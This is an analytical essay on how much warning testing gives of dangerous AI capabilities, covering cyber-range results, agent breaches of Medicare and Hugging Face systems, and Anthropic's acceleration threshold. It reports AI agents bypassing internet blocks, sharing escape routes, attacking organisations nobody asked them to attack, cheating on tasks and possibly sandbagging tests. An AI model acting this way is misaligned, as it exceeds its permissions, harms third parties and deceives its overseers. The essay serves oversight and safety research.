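AISI's next forecast was also wrong. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest test yet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed in April, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

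AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt and that the two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of ten attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 26%. Under a constant hazard rate, even a rise from 26% to 76% would require the horizon to grow fivefold, which would take about eight months at METR's latest pace. GPT-5.6 Sol was a current model in July, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. This is the clearest example so far of agents going from failure to near-certain success at a long,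 dangerous task within one model generation.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that the network was small and lacked the cloud services most companies use. A setup error also let the models skip the hard step of breaking into internal systems, so the result is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it may have had the same advantage. AISI plans to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

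The newer model was also faster and much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could make two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. Success rates alone would not have shown this improvement, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached 100%.

Results on Zero Energy alone would have given a forecaster no warning, but there were other signs. Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's earlier simulations by May. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. These signs suggested a more capable model, but not one that would succeed every time. The public learned how well GPT-6 Astra could do on Zero Energy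 only when AISI published the result, almost three months after the model's release.

### The incidents and their delays

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved some non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from documents the Australian government released. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the company began the review partly because of the attack on Hugging Face in July.

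OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Agency staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The government told the public on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

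The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least another 29 to tell the government. At METR's latest pace, the frontier time horizon would have grown by about 70% between the breach and OpenAI's email, so newer agents had probably already surpassed the ability the government was learning about.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, came to light much faster. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about strange activity on its own systems on 19 July. It connected its agents to the attack on 20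 July, nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face announced it, and said so publicly on 21 July.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three breaches of real organisations, which had happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic therefore disclosed the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta from 5 August. Google had disclosed an incident by 24 September, when Jose and Thomas mentioned it. AISI has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in its own cyber testing.

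| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Event to developer | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for its source | 9 days | 5 and 10 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

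Developers made all their disclosures after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. In OpenAI's case, at least, the July attack helped prompt the search that uncovered the June breach. If the victim had not noticed the July attack, the June breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

These delays probably understate the problem, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that a review had found its agents interacting in "unexpected ways" with US government websites (Ruskin, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and that it had made only 27 such incidents public (IBTimes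 UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested these claims, and the 80 incidents were not all successful attacks. If the figures are right, outsiders trying to track how often incidents happened could count only about a third of them.

Detection seems to have improved since July. On 20 September, an agent allegedly left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

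### Nine weeks of smaller signs

The Hugging Face attack had many precursors. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to get around the block on its internet access, but failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, partly by using information that agents had left for one another on an internal server. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed some of this activity around that time.

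On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the server failed because of the agents' heavy use. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

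The warning window was 64 days measured from the first attempt to get around the block, 46 days from the first success, 14 days from the first alert and 6 days from the second. The Medicare breach, the most serious precursor, came 22 days before the attack, but nobody knew about it until August.

OpenAI also had trouble with a model trained for long-running tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited internal use and that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The failures gave OpenAI an early warning, but that warning reached everyone else too late, because the company published its account on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended.

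Outsiders had the test scores about two months before the attack, when AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out along with advice to invest in stronger security. But those tests measured whether a model could break into a system when told to, not how often it would attack a real organisation that nobody had asked it to attack. A forecaster could have concluded from the scores that agents were becoming able to carry out such an attack and still have expected the first one to come from a criminal.

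AISI built a test of this behaviour after the incidents. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave it cyber evaluations in fully simulated environments, with its cyber safeguards off, and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the task. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a rate of 6.3%, fifty runs have a 96% chance of including at least one attack, so if the test had existed before July, fifty runs on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have given a warning. However, AISI already knew about the incidents when it designed the test, and a different OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

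That model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and outside testers had no chance to measure it. Yudkowsky's view allows for such a case, in which a jump in ability first appears in a system that only its developer has seen. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and reproduced some of the prototype's work, so the ability wasn't confined to one unusual model.

The agents also worked together, which tests of single agents don't capture. When one agent got past an obstacle, it could share what it had learned so the others could start from there. Suppose an attack has four hard steps and an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each. A single agent would complete the whole attack about once in 160,000 attempts. If 100 agents try each step independently and share every success, the group has about a 98% chance of completing all four. A tester who ran one agent ten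 times would almost certainly see only failures. The real agents were not independent, since many ran on the same model and probably had the same weaknesses, but sharing still makes single-agent success rates a poor guide to what a group can do.

### A warning, or the event itself?

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and the limited harm supports that reading. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected with cybersecurity tests. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics rather than patient records. In both cases, the agents appear to have been looking for answers to the tasks they had been given. OpenAI could still switch the agents off, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype, one of several pauses that year.

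The opposing reading is that the dangerous ability had already arrived. The Hugging Face attack barely qualifies as a long cyber operation. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, and investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the wider campaign. OpenAI describes it as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. The Medicare breach was much smaller and would not qualify.

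The limited harm is weak evidence that the ability was still immature, because how much harm the agents did depended on what they were trying to do. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers. A criminal with the same access could have done far more damage. Engadget attributes several days of disruption at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack. If that is accurate, people are already using similar abilities on purpose.

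OpenAI shut down a compromised server six days before the attack, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. But OpenAI responded in early July by repairing the route the agents had used and then restarting the tests. The agents found another route in about a day.

For attacks on an ordinary company, the second reading is more convincing. The agents had the ability, and only their aims limited the damage. For attacks on a well-defended target, the incidents are still a warning. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that even the Zero Energy results don't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. The incidents are also still a warning about agents sustaining themselves outside their developer's control, since the July agents depended on computers and models that OpenAI could shut down.

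The record partly supports both sides of the older debate. Christiano expected weaker versions of a dangerous event to come first, and they did, over nine weeks. Yudkowsky expected people to disagree about what such signs meant until it was too late, and the staff who saw the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

The time left also depends on how the July attack is interpreted. If the attack was the event being warned about, the warning window lasted at most 64 days and has closed. If it was a warning of a more serious attack or an escape, the window for that event was open by July, and nearly five months of it had passed by early December. That is long enough for the cyber time horizon to double at AISI's February pace.

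## Why a warning may be missed or arrive late

Developers took weeks or months to disclose the incidents of 2026, so most people heard about those precursors late. Testers can miss a precursor completely if they don't elicit the model's full abilities. Even a careful test can fail to give warning if its tasks are too easy or the model cheats. Sometimes only the developer has access to the relevant model, and its staff may be unsure what the results mean.

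### Tests run out of hard tasks

To measure a time horizon, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to do this for the best models. As a result, its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and it gave only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview. Once a model can do the longest tasks, its score stops rising even if its ability keeps improving.

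The larger task set that METR adopted in January 2026 helped only briefly. Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of its tasks.

If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, test tasks have to become about ten times as long each year to keep up. A test set that can measure 16-hour horizons today would need tasks of about 160 hours, or four working weeks, to remain useful in a year. Timing three people on each of ten such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of work for one person. At the same rate, the frontier horizon would have grown about 2.6-fold during the five months that AISI spent building Zero Energy.

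When tests saturate, developers have to rely on weaker evidence. In its August 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of its own models, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. According to a commentary on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

The February report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. In its review, METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's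 own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. That was a reasonable way to judge a model already in use, but a reviewer who needs months of public experience with a model can't give an early warning about it.

METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. Testers can start building the next test while models still fail most of the current one. Until the next test is ready, they can make the current tasks harder to pass by requiring 95% reliability, cutting the token budget or adding active defenders to a simulated network. They can also compare the cost of each success, as AISI did on Zero Energy.

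### When a model cheats or holds back

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats if it gets a passing score using a method the task doesn't allow, such as finding the expected answer instead of working it out.

The range from 11 to 270 hours spans 4.6 doublings, or almost 17 months of progress at METR's latest pace. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a model with an 11-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour operation about once in 24,000 attempts, while one with a 270-hour horizon would complete it two times in three. With a range this wide, the warning window might not have opened yet or might already have closed.

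Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It cheats in 40, and without cheating it succeeds in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 33%, but that assumes the model would have done as well on those runs, had it not cheated, as it did on the rest. The 33% is too high if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, and may be too low if it cheats whenever a shortcut is available, even on tasks it could do.

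The better figure also depends on the danger. A researcher who wants a faster training program gains nothing from an agent that makes the timer give a false reading. But in a cyber operation, much of the skill that worries testers is finding routes nobody intended, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for answers to a test. Testers should therefore publish the whole range and how often the model cheated. They can narrow the range by closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks.

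A model can also distort a test by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Its ability to recognise that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model could complete a dangerous task half the time, but recognises nine tests in ten and fails those on purpose. It would pass only 5% of its tests, and more runs would only make testers more confident in the wrong number. If they assumed a constant hazard rate, they would expect to wait another seven or eight months for a 50% pass rate.

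Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report argues that Anthropic could probably limit catastrophic harm from sandbagging across many tasks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight.

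Testers can compare a model's test results with its ordinary work. If an agent regularly finishes eight-hour jobs for a company's staff but fails similar two-hour tasks in a dangerous-capability test, something other than ability may be lowering its score. Testers can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few successful examples. A sudden large gain would suggest the model already had most of the skill.

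### Models that only the developer has seen

METR's public tracker covers released models, and Anthropic's best models in autumn 2026 were not among them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) between July and October. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August and said it had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

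An outsider who tests a public model one doubling behind the best internal one will underestimate the danger. Under a constant hazard rate, if the public model succeeded 1% of the time, the internal one would succeed 10% of the time, and if the public model succeeded 10% of the time, the internal one would succeed 32% of the time.

METR had inside access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an assessment based on records and interviews, in which METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic supplied the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could first use them. Mowshowitz lists the other evidence, including about 15 staff interviews, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently Anthropic turned computing power into better models.

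METR then found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

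Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7. He adds that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer, unreleased models made that argument harder to defend.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without its AI's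 help.

The timing supports this explanation, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assistance rather than from research AI did alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model also estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR's trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge such gains. Even if the estimate is right, research may be going only twice as fast, because that is the overall effect of a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work and no gain on the rest.

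The strongest objection to METR's headline number comes from Toby Ord, who proposed the constant hazard rate. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and with certain models left out, and got roughly the same answer almost every time. These checks only partly answer Ord's objection, because any later models built on the larger run would share its advantage. METR's finding about compute doesn't settle the point either, since a company whose computing power grows steadily can still put it into one unusually large run.

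Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. The company may have been catching up, or it may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

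METR itself raised other doubts. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. The earlier scores may also have understated Anthropic's progress at the time, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Members of METR's team did not fully agree with each other.

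### Anthropic's reply, and what outsiders could check

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI "is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

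That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold conclusions, such as how close the company thought it was to its own safety threshold, because a rival would learn little from such conclusions.

Other reviews have needed less secrecy. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

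Developers could regularly publish a capability score for each unreleased model and the date when most staff could first use it. Outsiders could then follow the trend without learning how the company produced it. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement while keeping the details private. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

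### What a faster pace does to the window

If progress goes 1.9 times as fast, any warning window shrinks by a factor of 1.9, because it still contains the same number of doublings. The table starts from Greenblatt's estimate that the horizon doubled every 135 days in early 2025, and shows how long the success rate would take to rise from 1% to 50%.

| Pace compared with early 2025 | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
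|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 20 months |
| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 9 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 times (bottom of METR's interval) | 8 months | 13 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 2.8 times (top of METR's interval) | 4 months | 7 months |

These figures assume that growth in time horizons sped up as much as growth in Anthropic's index, which nobody has shown. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth only about 1.2 times as fast as Greenblatt's estimate, and gives a window of ten months under a constant hazard rate. But METR's public tracker leaves out unreleased models, so six months is a reasonable pessimistic estimate of the window inside a company.

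Delays also matter more when the window is shorter. If people take four months to recognise a warning, they have eight months left of a 12-month window but only about two and a half of a six-and-a-half-month one. In this example, roughly doubling the pace cuts the time left to respond by more than two-thirds.

The pace may also keep rising. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

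### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold by July?

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have security that can stop the world's best-resourced hackers by that point, and to monitor all of its own AI development.

The August Risk Report covered models up to 15 July and concluded that they had not met the threshold. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's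 leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

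Anthropic then changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock market listing, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives the date of the earlier position.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR said | Days after 15 July |
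|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic: AI has not yet doubled the pace of research | 30 |
| 2 November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR: the July models may already have crossed it | 113 |
| 9 November | Anthropic: its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, though this is uncertain | 117 |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold | 118 |

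Anthropic based the last determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It could therefore say it had met the threshold while maintaining that Mythos 5.2 had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

If METR's suspicion was right, the public heard about the crossing at least 113 days late. At METR's latest pace, the frontier time horizon doubles in about that time. Under a constant hazard rate, if the best agents completed a task 10% of the time in July, the best agents would have completed it 32% of the time by the end of that delay. An early-warning threshold should leave a margin before serious danger. This one seems to have left one, since METR judged that the risk was still low, but the delay used up part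 of it.

The two sides may also have been measuring different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the company's current pace with its past pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.18 times the past pace, so AI would be speeding up current research by a factor of only about 1.6. The same evidence could put Anthropic close to a threshold based on past progress but well short of one based on AI's contribution. A policy that specifies only "a factor of 2" leaves the baseline open to dispute when someone has to make a decision.

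No one can measure the acceleration well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If METR's confidence interval kept the same proportions, a company that acted when the top of the interval reached 2 would act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waited for the bottom to reach 2 would act at about 2.5. A policy should specify which end of the interval triggers action, since the timing could differ by months.

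Anthropic's November decision offers a partial remedy, because a company that acts on expected progress doesn't have to wait for proof from a finished model. But deciding that a threshold has been met only starts a response. When 80,000 Hours published its account, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

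## Setting how often to test

Anthropic decided it had met its threshold 118 days after the date its August report covered. Some of that kind of delay is unavoidable, because tests and reviews take time, but a developer can choose how long to wait between tests. The worst time for an agent to start succeeding occasionally is just after a test. Nobody looks again until the next one, which takes time to run and report, and only then can anyone start putting safeguards in place. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the schedule has to satisfy this rule:

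interval between tests ≤ warning window − time to run and report a test − response time − safety margin

The interval runs from the start of one test to the start of the next. The window begins when the planned number of runs would reliably include a success, because the test could miss the capability before then.

### Two cases that differ only in the number of runs

Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, and an agent becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time. Under a constant hazard rate, a test of 300 runs gives about ten months' notice. If running and reporting the test takes 1.5 months and the response takes six, 2.5 months remain. If the developer keeps two weeks as a margin, it has to test every two months.

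If the testers run the agent only ten times, they can rely on seeing a success only 3.5 months ahead, while the test and response still take 7.5 months. Even with a new test every day, the safeguards would arrive four months late, so they have to be in place before any test shows a need for them.

Increasing a test from ten runs to 300 on one of AISI's simulated networks would cost about $25,000 and add more than six months of warning. A developer that tests with ten runs should therefore pay for more runs before paying for more frequent tests.

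| Situation | Window | Test and report | Response | Longest interval, before any margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs | 10 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 runs | 3.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | None (4 months short) |
| 300 runs, half the response prepared in advance | 10 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
| 300 runs, Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 | 16 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
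| 300 runs, horizon doubles every 7 months | 19 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | 11.5 months |
| 300 runs, pessimistic pace inside a company | 6 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | None (1.5 months short) |

A yearly test was almost frequent enough at the older seven-month doubling time, but it is far too infrequent at the current pace. The longest allowable interval between tests is also sensitive to small errors, falling from 2.5 months to two weeks if the ten-month window is really eight months. Allowing for that error would use up most of the interval, which is a strong reason to prepare part of the response in advance. The 300-run test gives no warning if an agent is already dangerous at a 1% success rate, as it may be in indiscriminate hacking.

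### How long testing and reporting take

Independent assessments have usually taken longer than 1.5 months to reach the public. METR started its first study of agents inside four companies in February 2026, and its *Featured Research* dates the public report to 19 May, about three months later. METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report came out on 8 May, more than two months after the end of February. If every test took about three months, the ten-month window would leave only one month between tests.

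A developer can act as soon as its own staff see a result, but governments and other companies usually have to wait for publication. A testing schedule that gives the developer enough time to respond can therefore be too infrequent for everyone else. If a developer gets results in two weeks, it can test every 3.5 months and still have six months to respond. For a government that gets the results after three months to have the same six months, the test would have to be run every month.

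### What happens between tests

Suppose an agent completes a dangerous task 1% of the time on the day of a test, and the testers miss this or decide to wait. The table shows what the agent's success rate would be at the next test.

| Time until the next test | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months, Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 3% | 4% |
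| 6 months | 23% | 8% | 10% |
| 12 months | 63% | 25% | 32% |

At the current pace, the success rate rises as much in three months as it did in six at the older pace. Halving the interval between tests doesn't fully make up for this, because the response takes as long as before. With the ten-month window, quarterly tests leave 5.5 months for the response and six-monthly tests leave 2.5. A yearly test may not begin until two months after the agent starts to succeed more than half the time.

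Outside evaluations have been irregular. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and the next, of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. METR measured other models' time horizons and ran its four-company study in the meantime. But the 219 days between the two reports are long enough for time horizons to double twice, which would raise a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 32%.

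Testing more often can also make each test worse. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it finished a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

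Testing every six months instead of every three shortens the warning by up to three months. Weak elicitation can shorten it more. On AISI's short cyber tasks, a low token limit hid about ten months' worth of progress. Careful testing twice a year could therefore give more warning than careless testing every quarter, but with a ten-month window neither leaves six months to respond. A developer could run a small set of automated tests every few weeks and start the full test early when the scores rise.

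### Testing when something changes

A fixed testing schedule is easy to follow and easy for outsiders to check, but models don't improve at an even pace. The jump to Claude Mythos Preview may have raised the success rate on some tasks from 1% to 53% in two months. Tests two months apart might have measured only those two rates and missed the rise between them.

A developer could instead test whenever training compute has doubled. If a model takes five times as much compute to train as its predecessor, this rule would require two tests before training ends. The rule works well for jumps that come from unusually large training runs, as the jump to Mythos Preview may have, but it misses improvements that need little or no training, such as the better tools that SWE-agent gave GPT-4 Turbo.

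The ability gained from a given amount of extra compute is also hard to predict. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would remain safe through a sixfold increase in scale. In the same October 2024 review, Anthropic said it could not predict such a buffer with confidence with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Yudkowsky thinks this smoothness may not last.

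A developer can also run a full test whenever scores on general tests rise by a set amount, whatever caused the improvement. In the ten-month case, the longest interval of 2.5 months equals 0.7 doublings of the horizon, or about 3.5 points on Epoch's index by the rule of thumb that Naam cites. The developer would therefore fully test any model that scored at least 3.5 points above the last one fully tested. If progress sped up, the tests would come closer together, but the response would not get quicker. A general score may also fail to show when an agent gets past a blocking step.

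Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6, which would have triggered a full test. But if the developer had scored only the finished model, that test would have come after the whole jump had happened. To catch a jump between releases, the developer has to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Suppose the horizon grows 7.3-fold during a three-month training run, and testers examine four evenly spaced checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model. Under a constant hazard rate, they would find success rates of 6%, 18%, 35% and 53% on the task that the previous model completed 1% of the time. The first result would come about ten weeks before the end of training, which is too late for a response that takes six months, but the developer can pause the run while it prepares. An unfinished model may lack the later training that makes it a capable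 agent, so testers may have to fine-tune a copy to see what it can do.

A test before first internal use covers models the public never sees. A rule tied to public release would not have required tests of Anthropic's three unreleased models. But testing before first internal use can still be too late for agents that have tools during training. The OpenAI agent that tried to get around its internet restrictions on 8 May was in a training run. A developer needs to test a checkpoint of such an agent before training gives it tools that can reach outside systems.

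Checkpoint tests give the earliest notice of a jump in capability, and tests before internal use should catch anything the checkpoint tests miss. Testing on a regular schedule is still useful for models already in use, because better tools and prompts can make an old model more capable.

### What company policies and laws require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models in use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model that goes into use the day after that date may therefore go unreported for seven months, which would leave outsiders three months to respond in a ten-month window. Going by the dates in The Next Web, Anthropic's August report used the full 30 days.

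The policy requires faster reporting on some internal models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, if those risks concern automated research or misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If outsiders need six months to respond, Anthropic would have to make it within three months of the ability becoming detectable to give them enough time.

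These deadlines cover publishing, not testing. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, which makes it hard to write a fixed testing schedule into the policy. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically for cyber operations.

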